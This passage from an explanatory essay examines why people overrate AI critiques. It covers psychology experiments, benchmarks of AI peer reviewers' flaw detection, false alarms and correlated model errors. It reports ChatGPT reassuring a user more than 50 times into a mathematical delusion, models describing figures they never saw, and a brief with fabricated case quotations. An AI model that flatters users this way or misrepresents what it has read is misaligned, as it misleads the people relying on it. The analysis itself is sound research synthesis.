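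Palod and colleagues also calculated what share of the answers people accepted were wrong. They write that arguments for and against were the only format that lowered this share compared with the answer alone. But in their table, all four formats lowered it, from 47.3% to between 40.9% and 43.9%.

These differences are uncertain because each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on about 100 judgements from 25 people. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54.2% to 46.9%, is about one standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. The 14.6-point rise for traces is stronger evidence, at a little over two standard errors, but that calculation treats each person's four judgements as independent, which they may not be.

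Participants' ratings of the traces are more worrying for anyone who judges a review by how good it feels. After each problem, people reported whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted more of the answers (86.7%, against 35.6% when they found it unhelpful) but judged fewer of them correctly (55.8%, against 66.7%). The sense of understanding may not have caused the higher acceptance, since people who had already decided that an answer was right may have rated its explanation more kindly.

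Each problem the AI answered had a correct solution, and a trace could show the steps towards it. A trace from a review might similarly show whether the chatbot had worked through the founder's cash flow month by month, but it would probably show less about a contract that was never part of the conversation.

### Waiting, effort and apparent confidence

Reviews can also look thorough because of how they are delivered. In five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, Buell and Norton (2011, *The Labor Illusion*) found that people could prefer a site that made them wait over one that returned the same results instantly, if the slower site showed that it was working. They attribute this partly to reciprocity, meaning that people value a service more when it seems to have made an effort for them.

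Chatbots commonly display signals of this kind, such as a running list of the documents they have opened. If the labour illusion carries over, the founder would value a four-minute review more than the same review delivered in four seconds. But Buell and Norton measured how much people valued a service, and she could appreciate the effort without concluding that the chatbot would have caught a fatal flaw. A review that takes longer can also be better, and the list of documents would help her if she noticed that the supply contract was missing.

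The hiring experiment casts some doubt on waiting time as a cue. Participants who saw no reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the brief reasoning took to appear, but they agreed with the AI less than the group that saw brief reasoning. The group with extensive reasoning waited longer still, and its agreement was no higher than with brief reasoning. However, these waits lasted only seconds. Text appeared at 20 words per second, so the printed example would have taken about three seconds in its brief form and nine in its extensive form.

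A quick reply can itself be impressive. In the first of seven experiments in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 113 people watched another person and a robot decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They rated how confident each seemed on a scale from 0 to 100, and took faster responses as a sign of greater confidence. They also rated the robot as more confident than the person, at 54.2 on average compared with 45.7, even though the researchers had used the same rules to generate both sets of choices, making them equally accurate and equally fast.

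The difference persisted when the researchers called the AI a computer algorithm and showed no picture of a robot. The difference was smaller, at 63.2 against 59.1, when participants decided which of two countries had the larger population. In another experiment, participants made their own choices about the images and then saw conflicting advice, and they switched more often when the advice came from the algorithm.

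Beliefs about ability seem to explain part of this. In the last experiment, participants watched one algorithm perform well and another perform badly. They later rated the first as more confident (58.9 against 55.1), even though the two were now equally accurate. Colombatto and Fleming found no overall difference in rated confidence between the AI and the person when the task was recognising emotions in faces, which people may not expect machines to do well.

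A founder may therefore expect more assurance from a chatbot that checks her arithmetic than from one that judges whether customers will put up with older laptops. The chatbot's omissions could be particularly dangerous. If she assumes that it is sure of its judgements, she may think it didn't mention the contract because there was nothing to say about it. This inference goes beyond the experiments, in which the AI always made a visible choice and was never described as a chatbot.

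The tone of the text matters too. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026), participants were more likely to accept AI recommendations that expressed high confidence, even when these were wrong, and they rated a confident system as more useful. Expressions of low confidence led people to reject accurate recommendations. Readers could likewise give too much weight to a review with the line "no critical issues found".

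### From perceived scrutiny to certainty

If the founder thinks the review was thorough, she will probably feel surer of a plan that survived it. In 2008, the psychologists Jamie Barden and Richard Petty led people to believe that they had thought more or less about an issue than they really had. Those who believed they had thought a lot were more certain of their opinions, although they had done no more thinking than the others.

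Barden and Petty called this the thoughtfulness heuristic. Opinions that people have thought through are often sounder, so people feel more certain of an opinion when they believe they have thought about it carefully. The founder will believe this after an evening spent answering objections, and she will be partly right. These experiments don't show whether she also gains certainty from the thinking she attributes to a chatbot, because they concerned people's impressions of their own thinking.

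An earlier set of experiments, from 2002, comes closer to what she did. Zakary Tormala and Petty had students argue against a message in favour of new compulsory exams. All the students read the same arguments, but the researchers told some that the arguments were strong and others that they were weak. Students who resisted the message became more certain of their original opinion only if they believed its arguments were strong.

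The students' inference was reasonable, because surviving a strong attack is evidence in an idea's favour, as Mayo's severity principle implies. They went wrong because the description of the attack was unrelated to its actual strength. The founder creates a similar description when she tells the chatbot to attack as hard as it can. After answering eight manageable objections, she may believe her idea has survived the hardest attack available. No one has shown that a prompt has the same effect as the researchers' label, but the two are similar enough to make the popular request for a "brutal" review look risky.

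Resisting an attack can also make people less sure of their opinion. Tormala, Joshua Clarkson and Petty found in 2006 that this could happen to people who thought they had resisted a message badly, even though they had not changed their minds. The founder might likewise lose confidence after giving a weak answer about repair times, which would be reasonable if the objection was a good one.

*Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) reports an experiment in which 440 people assessed their own judgements when a computer recommendation disagreed with them. Confidence was lower when the advice was presented as coming from AI, and the decline was larger among those who rejected it. This also goes against the simple prediction that rejecting objections raises confidence.

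One possible explanation is that a contrary recommendation leaves a disagreement open, while an objection with a reason gives the user something to refute. A founder who has answered the point about delivery costs may feel that she has settled it, in a way that someone who merely overrules a machine does not. People who reject advice may also differ from those who accept it in ways that affect their confidence, so the comparison doesn't establish that rejecting the advice made them less sure.

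The format of a critique might also make readers more certain. In 2008, Derek Rucker, Petty and Pablo Briñol compared messages with the same content that were framed as considering either one side or both. Readers formed much the same opinions, but were more certain of them when the message appeared to consider both sides. Chatbot reviews often list strengths and weaknesses under separate headings. That layout may suggest a balanced examination even when every weakness listed is trivial, though the experiments did not test AI reviews.

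Actual arguments for both sides are more useful than a two-sided frame, but they don't reliably make people's confidence accurate. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language, each with two possible answers. Each person got four questions and could question GPT-3.5, whose initial answer was right for three of them. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

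Reading both arguments made people less inclined to follow the model, and they did better on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the 69% scored without the arguments. Accepting the model's initial answer every time would have scored 75%. Readers of both arguments gave worse probability estimates, with an average Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the other group. The Brier score is based on the squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, so lower is better.

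In the 2023 study *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, people who saw explanations for and against a claim were less confident than people who saw retrieved evidence, both when their judgements were correct and when they were wrong. Arguments on both sides can therefore make readers more hesitant without helping them recognise their mistakes. Doing more research doesn't always help either. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people searched online to check a model's answers and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

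### Practice at resisting objections

Answering weak objections may also make the founder more resistant to a better one. In the early 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire proposed that exposure to weakened attacks on a belief, along with refutations of them, can help people resist stronger attacks later. He compared this process to vaccination, and the idea is known as inoculation theory.

McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tested this on beliefs that participants had rarely heard anyone question, such as the value of brushing one's teeth after every meal. People who had dealt with weak attacks and their refutations held on to these beliefs better than people who had read only supporting arguments. The protection extended to arguments that had not appeared in the earlier attacks. McGuire proposed that a mild attack shows people their belief is vulnerable and motivates them to defend it,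 and that refuting the attack gives them practice.

This process can occur even when the belief is false. Suppose the founder answers the chatbot's eight objections, and a week later her accountant warns her that the supply contract forbids leasing. Inoculation theory suggests that answering those objections could make her more resistant to the warning, even though none of them concerned contracts. She might reply that a wholesaler would never enforce such a clause. The weak review would then have missed the flaw and also made a later, better review less effective.

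The comparison has limits. McGuire's participants were defending familiar beliefs against persuasive messages, whereas the founder can settle the accountant's point by reading the clause. She seems more likely to resist a warning that is harder to check, such as one that demand for refurbished laptops won't last. She could also learn from good objections that her plan has more weaknesses than she thought, and so take the accountant more seriously.

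### AI critics and staged dissent

Long before chatbots, organisations whose groups agreed too readily sometimes appointed a devil's advocate to argue against the preferred option. A chatbot told to attack an idea resembles a devil's advocate, so it matters whether staged disagreement works as well as disagreement from someone who really thinks the group is wrong.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared the quantity and quality of the solutions people produced when they faced a devil's advocate or a sincere dissenter. Some participants knew that the devil's advocate agreed with the assigned position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some knew neither. The sincere dissenter led to better results in all three cases, even when the advocate believed the assigned argument, which suggests that assigning the role itself weakened the effect.

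Nemeth and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which a devil's advocate seemed to prompt people mainly to strengthen their initial view. Sincere dissent did more to make them consider alternatives. The founder responded like the people who heard a devil's advocate. She answered each objection with a reason her plan could still work, and never asked whether to sell the laptops instead of leasing them.

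In a 1990 meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier experiments, Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than simply giving people an expert's recommendation. This does not contradict Nemeth and colleagues, who compared devil's advocacy with sincere criticism. Devil's advocacy can be better than no criticism and still be worse than sincere criticism.

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied real and role-played disagreement together. They had groups of three repeatedly divide money between two alternatives, and looked at whether the groups kept backing a losing choice. Some groups had members who had initially preferred different options, and some had a member who played devil's advocate. Groups that had both were less inclined to stick with a losing choice. In this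 setting, the procedure helped people who already disagreed, so the result gives a founder who works alone little reason to rely on it.

An AI critic resembles the role-player in that the user assigns its position, can ask for the opposite a minute later, and knows that it will lose nothing if the business fails. De Jong, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025), in *Confirmation Bias as a Cognitive Resource in LLM-Supported Deliberation*, argue that language models make poor challengers because they lack real goals, beliefs and social stakes, which can make their arguments feel artificial. A founder could then easily discount even an accurate objection as something the chatbot produced because she had asked for it.

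But sincerity matters less for finding a specific flaw than for making people think. If the founder uploads the contract and the chatbot quotes the clause that forbids leasing, the clause is just as binding as if a worried friend had found it. People may also see a chatbot as more authoritative than a colleague playing a role. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the chatbot objective, and de Jong and colleagues themselves warn that people defer to chatbots too readily. The research on human role-players is therefore a reason to expect AI objections to be less effective than sincere ones, but we can't tell from it how much less.

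The existing studies of AI devil's advocates do not resolve this. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) studied 48 people in 12 groups, each with three senior members and one junior. The groups discussed whom to promote and which company to contract with. In one of their two discussions, a system built on GPT-4o added a counterargument about every eight messages.

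When the AI took part, participants' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and with the process from 5.10 to 5.55. Junior members also became more satisfied, but their sense of psychological safety (how freely they felt able to speak) did not change significantly. The questionnaires measured how people felt about their decisions, not how good the decisions were. Satisfaction could have risen because the counterarguments improved the decisions, or only because they made the discussion feel more complete.

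Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues reported more direct evidence of a benefit in 2024. They studied groups that made decisions with the help of an AI model's recommendations, and added a devil's advocate powered by a language model. When the devil's advocate argued against the AI's recommendation, it showed some potential to help groups rely on it more appropriately. But people may find it easier to accept criticism of an AI's recommendation than of a business they have spent months planning.

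De Jong and colleagues suggest using AI criticism as a rehearsal. People would first develop their ideas alone. A language model would then help them argue their case more persuasively, offer a little affirmation to make them more committed to it, and finally raise the objections they were likely to meet. The researchers are willing to strengthen people's bias towards their own ideas because a group with other views would examine the arguments afterwards. The founder has no such group, so if she signs the lease after answering the chatbot, nobody with other views will have examined her arguments.

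## How many flaws AI reviewers catch

If the founder relies on the chatbot alone, she needs to know what share of flaws it catches. Researchers have measured this for AI reviews of scientific papers, usually by adding flaws to real papers and counting how many the reviews report. The detection rates range from about 1% to about 90%, depending on the system, its instructions and the kind of flaw.

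### The AAAI-26 pilot

The largest trial is especially useful because it covered both what people thought of the reviews and how many flaws the system found. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how AAAI-26, a major AI conference, added one clearly labelled AI review to every paper in its full review phase in late 2025. The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Its reviews contained no scores, and human reviewers still assessed every paper.

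The system took OpenAI's GPT-5 through a fixed series of stages. Five of them each looked for one kind of weakness:

- **Story:** whether the paper filled a real gap and its evidence supported the main claim.
- **Presentation:** whether a researcher could follow the paper.
- **Evaluations:** whether the experiments and comparisons were adequate.
- **Correctness:** whether the equations, proofs and algorithms held up.
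- **Significance:** how the work compared with earlier research.

The model could run code in the evaluations and correctness stages and search the web in the significance stage. It then combined its findings into a draft, checked the draft against the paper for unsupported criticisms, and wrote the final review.

Authors and committee members answered 5,834 questionnaires about individual reviews, some by AI and some by people. They rated statements about each review from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, they rated AI reviews 0.48 points higher than human reviews for thoroughness, 0.67 higher for identifying technical errors, and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. But they also agreed more strongly that AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, by 0.38 points, and contained technical errors of their own, by 0.22.

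Reviewers and senior committee members also answered questions about each AI review. About half (49.4%) agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, while 14.0% disagreed. Nearly as many (46.6%) agreed that it had found problems a human would have struggled to catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

These ratings are related to perceived scrutiny but don't measure it. The questionnaire had no question about how likely a review was to catch a serious flaw, and we can't subtract a detection rate from 0.48 points on an agreement scale. Respondents may also have had stronger opinions than people who chose not to respond.

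Biswas and colleagues measured detection with SPECS, a benchmark they built from 120 papers accepted at the previous year's conference. A language model made 783 separate edits to these papers, each introducing one flaw, and another model judged whether the review of the altered paper identified that flaw. The full system's reviews identified 63.9% of the flaws, compared with 42.9% for reviews written from a single prompt.

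| Type of flaw | Single prompt | Stage for that type | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The significance stage identified 82 of the 154 flaws of its type, but the final reviews reported only 69, so at least 13 flaws that the stage found were missing from the final reviews. The last stages merged five sets of findings and removed criticisms that seemed unsupported, and either step could have dropped these flaws. An author could therefore have received a clean review even though the model had identified a flaw.

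Survey respondents noticed the same weakness. In their written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of novelty, significance and impact.

The difference in detection rates between types of flaw matters for a decision. Suppose again that a plan has a 40% chance of a fatal flaw and the reviewer raises no false alarms. After a clean review, the chance of a fatal flaw would be 14% at the detection rate for correctness and 27% at the rate for significance.

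However, not all the seeded flaws were serious. When two people checked a sample of 35, they both accepted only 22 as errors that a reviewer should report, including just three of the seven significance flaws. A reviewer that left out one of the others may have been right to do so. If 22 in 35 is typical of the whole benchmark, the system could have caught as few as 42% of the serious flaws, if it reported every trivial one, or as many as 100%, if it reported no trivial ones.

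### Real errors and Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Seeded flaws may also differ from the mistakes scientists make. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) used real mistakes. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) divides a paper into segments and allocates computing effort to each according to its needs. It then examines each segment closely, with the whole paper as context, and merges the results into one report.

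PAT found 26 (89.7%) of 29 errors that had led to corrections or retractions. A single call to the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found 16 (55.2%). In one mathematics paper, the single call accepted a false claim that the main theorem depended on, while PAT constructed a counterexample. Because the sample had only 29 errors, PAT's true detection rate for errors like these could plausibly be between 74% and 96%.

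The errors came from SPOT, a benchmark of 91 acknowledged errors in 83 papers. Son, Hong and colleagues built it for *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), and the best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of SPOT's errors. Jayaram and colleagues report that figure beside their own but warn that the two are not directly comparable. They used only the errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science, which excluded the duplicated images that o3 had missed. Their grader was also less strict than the original, accepting any logically equivalent description of an error.

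With four attempts at each paper, o3 had already found 62.6% of equation and proof errors, so the improvement since 2025 is smaller than a jump from 21% to 90% would suggest. Son and colleagues chose papers from 2024 onwards so that models would be unlikely to have seen them in training, but a newer model such as Gemini 3.1 Pro may have seen some.

### Why satisfied authors can't vouch for a review

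Before these results came out, Google had offered PAT to authors preparing papers for two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 papers. Jayaram and colleagues report that 97% of the 124 authors who answered the survey at STOC and 92.1% of the 733 at ICML would use it again.

Reports differ on how many people found the ICML feedback helpful. Jayaram and colleagues write that 90.7% of 733 respondents found it very or mostly helpful. The conference's blog post, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, gives 73.3% of 869 responses. Leaving out some of the 869 responses could not explain the difference, because the smaller group includes more people who found the feedback helpful, about 665 compared with about 637.

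For STOC, Jayaram and colleagues report 92.7%. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff (2025) report 97% in *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists*, counting only people who agreed to let Google publish their feedback. *NeurIPS Supports Authors with Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT)*, a later announcement by Deisenroth, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, reports 94%.

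Whichever figures are right, we can't use them to work out how many flaws PAT missed. Authors know which errors it reported and how useful those reports were. If it missed an error that they had also missed, their paper still looks sound to them.

Another survey question comes closer to measuring detection. Among ICML authors whose papers contained theory, 35.4% said PAT had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. If they were right, that share equals the proportion of papers with such a gap multiplied by PAT's detection rate. The detection rate would then be 89% if 40% of the papers had such a gap, but only 44% if 80% did.

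At STOC, 11.6% of survey respondents reported a gap of this kind. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that ICML papers may be less rigorous, which would mean a higher p. But PAT might also have caught a smaller share of the gaps in STOC's harder proofs, and the survey can't separate these explanations.

The satisfaction ratings from the surveys and the detection rate on SPOT also come from different versions of PAT. The surveyed authors received feedback from a version built on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an older model.

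### Harder flaws and newer systems

The same model can score much lower on a different set of flaws. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) produced 713 altered machine-learning papers, each with an error that invalidated one of its main claims. They discarded an error if the model that wrote it could find it again in a fresh session. Five models then had up to ten guesses to locate each remaining error. GPT-5 did best, but it located only 39.1% of them, and only 19.2% with its first three guesses.

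GPT-5 was also the model behind the AAAI-26 system, which found 63.9% of the flaws in SPECS. The staged process probably accounts for some of the difference, but Xi and colleagues had also removed the easier errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) also discarded a first set of planted errors, which were so basic that models caught nearly all of them, and used subtler ones instead. A benchmark's detection rate therefore depends partly on how difficult its designer chose to make it.

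*Beyond Imitation* (2026) suggests two possible reasons why review systems had trouble with errors in withdrawn papers. One is that natural errors may be harder to find than even the subtler seeded ones. The other is that the systems were designed for machine-learning conferences, whereas most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics.

*Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) tests whether bad reasoning changes an AI review at all. Dycke and Gurevych altered 133 papers so that a claim no longer followed from the evidence, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. They also made versions with only harmless edits, such as switching between American and British spelling. They compared the reviews of both versions with reviews of the original on the number of comments about soundness, the tone and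 the score.

None of the 12 review systems reacted significantly more to the faulty reasoning than to the harmless edits. Dycke and Gurevych checked the method with a simulated reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered its score, and the method detected it. But the method might have missed a system that caught the flaw only occasionally, because the averages would have changed less. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, were also much weaker than current ones.

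Newer systems do catch faulty reasoning. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), an open-source tool called OpenAIReview, running on GPT-5.5, found 70.0% of reasoning errors and 71.6% of all seeded flaws. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) compared two older models that anyone can download, also on research papers.

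| Test | Papers | Lowest detection rate | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | 24 | 12.3% | 71.6% |
| Litvak, psychology | 10 | 30% | 71% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | 15 | 1.1% | 70.6% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | 15 | 1.7% | 81.1% |
| Alharbi, machine learning | 55 | 6% | 25% |

OpenReviewer-8B, a small model, had the lowest figures in the tests by Zubeldia and colleagues. Its developers had trained it on about 79,000 conference reviews, but it hardly ever found an error.

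Price is also a poor guide to how many errors a reviewer will catch. In Litvak's test, a commercial service that cost about $50 per paper caught 57 of the 100 errors, while GPT-5.5 caught 71 for about 30 cents per paper.

### What the detection rate depends on

A user's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave three leading models the same one-sentence request for a referee report on each astrophysics paper. GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions on what to check raised Claude to 53.3% and Gemini to 37.3%, but made almost no difference to GPT-5.5.

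The researchers also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. With the one-sentence request, it read each paper and replied without using its tools, and it found 28.8% of the astrophysics errors. With the detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check calculations and found 61.0%.

Even then, it never downloaded a cited paper to check the citation, and it caught only 26.7% of the citation errors. The researchers' own system, SKEPTHICAL, was required to read the cited papers and caught 46.7%. This suggests that a review might make little use of the founder's supply contract even if she uploaded it. She would do better to ask the chatbot to quote the clauses relevant to leasing.

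In Alharbi's tests, the two models found 12.1% of 145 seeded errors after an ordinary request, and 22.2% when instructed to cross-check the paper's claims. In half of the reviews for which they had received only text, they still described the paper's figures. A reader would naturally assume the models had seen the figures, so it is risky to infer from a review what a model has read.

It's harder to say which types of flaw AI finds easily. Correctness errors were the easiest type to find in SPECS, and GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found 91.1% of the mathematical errors that Zubeldia and colleagues put into machine-learning papers. But OpenAIReview found only 47.3% of the small changes that Nguyen and colleagues made to equations, compared with 85.2% of errors in experimental design or analysis. So the founder can't assume that AI is generally good at checking mathematics.

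Findings are more consistent for judgements about a whole piece of work. Nguyen and colleagues compared AI and human reviews and found that people wrote 39% of all comments but 80% of those about novelty and other paper-wide issues. This fits the low detection rate for significance in SPECS.

Missing information seems particularly hard to notice. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statement that it reported all its measures and exclusions. Without that statement, a careful reader would ask whether the researchers had left out unfavourable results, but no AI reviewer did. The founder's plan similarly omits the wholesaler's terms for supplying the laptops.

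### False alarms

Most of these benchmarks measured only how well the systems detected flaws. Zubeldia and colleagues also had each system review unaltered copies of the papers, and checked whether the problems it reported were real. For most systems, fewer than 10% of the reported problems were clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Of those made by the leading systems, 30% were clearly false for astrophysics papers and 67% for machine-learning papers.

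These percentages are shares of reported problems, whereas the false alarm rate, f, is a share of sound papers. SKEPTHICAL reported 106 problems in the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, and three were clearly false, so at most three papers, or 20%, received a clearly false report. GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions made nine clearly false reports about the 15 machine-learning papers, which could have affected between one and nine papers, so f could be between 7% and 60%. The rate for serious flaws may be lower, since some of the false reports may have concerned minor problems.

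Son and colleagues counted false alarms more strictly and got a much worse result. They treated every problem that o3 reported as false unless it matched an error in SPOT, and only 6.1% did. A few of the others may have been real errors that nobody had documented, although they thought this very unlikely after looking at examples.

Some models find fault with almost everything. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) found that three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they received, and one of them did so for nearly every article. A manual check of some of these claims found that some were false, some trivial and some plausible. Suppose 40% of plans have a fatal flaw, and a reviewer reports one in 95% of the flawed plans and 90% of the sound ones. Its report then raises the probability that a plan has a fatal flaw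 only from 40% to 41%.

Experts can often recognise a false alarm. Cohen-Addad and Woodruff write that STOC authors filtered out the tool's mistakes and used the rest of its feedback as a starting point for their own checks. Only 55.8% of respondents described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. The founder may struggle to tell whether an objection about contract law is a false alarm.

The number of complaints is somewhat informative when one system reviews many pieces of work. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 averaged 22 comments on poorly received papers and 16 on well-received ones. When they paired a weaker paper with a stronger one, the weaker paper got more comments 83% of the time. The founder has only one review of one plan, so she can't tell whether eight objections is many or few.

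### When a clean review deserves confidence

All of these benchmarks consist of research papers, so they don't give detection rates for business plans, policies, forecasts or code security. The experiment with court reviewers described earlier was outside science, but it measured how accurate people were with an assistant's help. A system that finds 70% of the flaws in psychology papers might find more or fewer in a plan to lease laptops.

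The benchmarks also leave out flaws like the founder's, a clause in a contract that the chatbot never saw. Son and colleagues excluded errors that a reader could identify only with outside material, and Xi and colleagues required errors to be detectable from the paper itself.

The founder has more reason to be confident in her arithmetic. The best systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested found 91.1% of numerical errors in both fields. Suppose she gives a strong model her full budget, asks it to recompute every figure and checks that it did. If the chance of a serious numerical error was 10% beforehand, and the model detects errors at the same rate with no false alarms, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1%.

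The risk that remains in the plan as a whole depends heavily on how she obtained the review. If the plan had a 40% chance of a fatal flaw beforehand, a review that found none would lower that chance only to 37% at the rate Gemini 3.1 Pro caught flaws in machine-learning papers when given a one-sentence request. At the rate GPT-5.5 achieved with detailed instructions, the chance would fall to 11%. The same tool can also vary from day to day. Deisenroth and colleagues warned authors that PAT might use less computation on papers submitted in the last day or two before the deadline.

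Any detection rate she looks up will also soon be out of date. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.4 caught 56 or 60 errors in March 2026, depending on its settings, and GPT-5.5 caught 66 or 71 in June. Newer models don't always do better. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 52 errors and the older Opus 4.6 caught 59, although differences this small could be due to chance. Stronger models have come out since, so the best AI reviewers probably now catch more errors than the models tested. Someone who stopped trusting AI reviews in 2025, when the best model found about a fifth of the errors in SPOT, may now have a negative scrutiny gap and dismiss a warning that is probably right.

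## Why repeated checks and second models add less than they seem to

A founder who knows that one AI review can miss a fatal flaw may ask the chatbot to check again or paste the plan into a second chatbot. If the new check finds nothing serious, she will probably feel surer of the plan, but she has reason to only if that check could have caught what the first one missed.

Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto, asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him every time. In May 2025, he spent 300 hours over 21 days talking to it, and it convinced him that he had discovered a kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting global payments. The New York Times reported his story that August, and DT Next reprinted the article as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*.

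ChatGPT's fiftieth check of his ideas added very little to the first, because each answer continued a conversation in which it had already called them revolutionary. Fifty independent checks would have been a severe test. Even if each had only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a false discovery, all 50 would miss it only about 0.5% of the time.

Brooks finally described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. But when the reporters gave excerpts of the ChatGPT conversation to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 and had them write the next reply, both models responded much as ChatGPT had, wherever they joined the conversation. The reporters concluded that Gemini had been sceptical because Brooks presented the whole story in his first message, instead of building it up over weeks. ChatGPT might have been sceptical too in a fresh conversation, if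 he had turned off the memory feature that carries information over from earlier chats.

According to the court's opinion in *Noland v. Land of the Free, L.P.*, published on FindLaw, a California lawyer drafted his briefs, "enhanced" them with ChatGPT and ran the results through other AI platforms to check for errors. He then filed them without reading the enhanced versions. In September 2025, the state's Court of Appeal found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated and ordered him to pay $10,000.

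Mixon (2025), in *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, identifies the checking tools as Claude, Gemini and Grok. Mixon, a managing attorney at the same court who was writing in a personal capacity, argues that the tools received properly formatted citations and could not detect the fabrication. That is plausible, but the opinion does not record the tools' output, so they may have produced warnings that the lawyer overlooked. He could have found the problem by opening the cases. For example, the brief quoted *Schimmel v. Levin*, a real case, on summary judgment, which the case never mentions.

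### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

If three reviewers each catch 60% of fatal flaws and their misses are independent, all three will miss about 6% of the flaws (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

Now suppose that 30% of the flaws are undetectable to all three reviewers, perhaps because they are in documents that nobody uploaded. These are shared blind spots, flaws that several reviewers miss for the same reason. If each reviewer catches six in seven (about 86%) of the other flaws, it still catches 60% overall, so testing the reviewers one at a time would show no difference. But together they now miss 0.30 + 0.70 × (1/7)³, or about 30%, of all flaws.

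The table shows what this means for a plan with a 40% chance of a fatal flaw before any review, assuming the reviewers raise no false alarms.

| Number of clean reviews | Flaws missed, independent reviewers | Remaining risk | Flaws missed, 30% invisible to all | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 21% | 40% | 21% |
| 2 | 16% | 10% | 31% | 17% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 30% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 30% | 17% |

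When reviewers share blind spots, a second review helps somewhat and later ones add almost nothing. A founder who assumes her three reviewers are independent will estimate the remaining risk at 4% when it is actually 17%. Her scrutiny gap is about 0.24, even if she knows exactly how good each reviewer is.

Extra reviewers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each of three reviewers reports a serious flaw in 10% of sound plans, independently of the others. At least one of them will then report a flaw in 27% of sound plans, so fewer sound plans get three clean reviews. If the reviewers share blind spots, the remaining risk of a serious flaw is 23% after one clean review and 22% after three.

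Real reviewers rarely divide flaws so neatly into visible and invisible ones. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a more general formula for two models that judge the same claims. If we treat accepting a false claim as missing a flaw, and write m₁ and m₂ for the shares of flaws that two reviewers miss, the share that both miss is:

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

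ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is zero if the misses are independent. For two reviewers that each miss 40% of flaws, the formula gives 0.16 + 0.24ρ. If they always miss the same flaws, ρ is 1 and the second review catches nothing new. The example with 30% invisible flaws corresponds to a ρ of about 0.64.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison, covering more than 350 models, most of them answering multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked randomly among the three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time.

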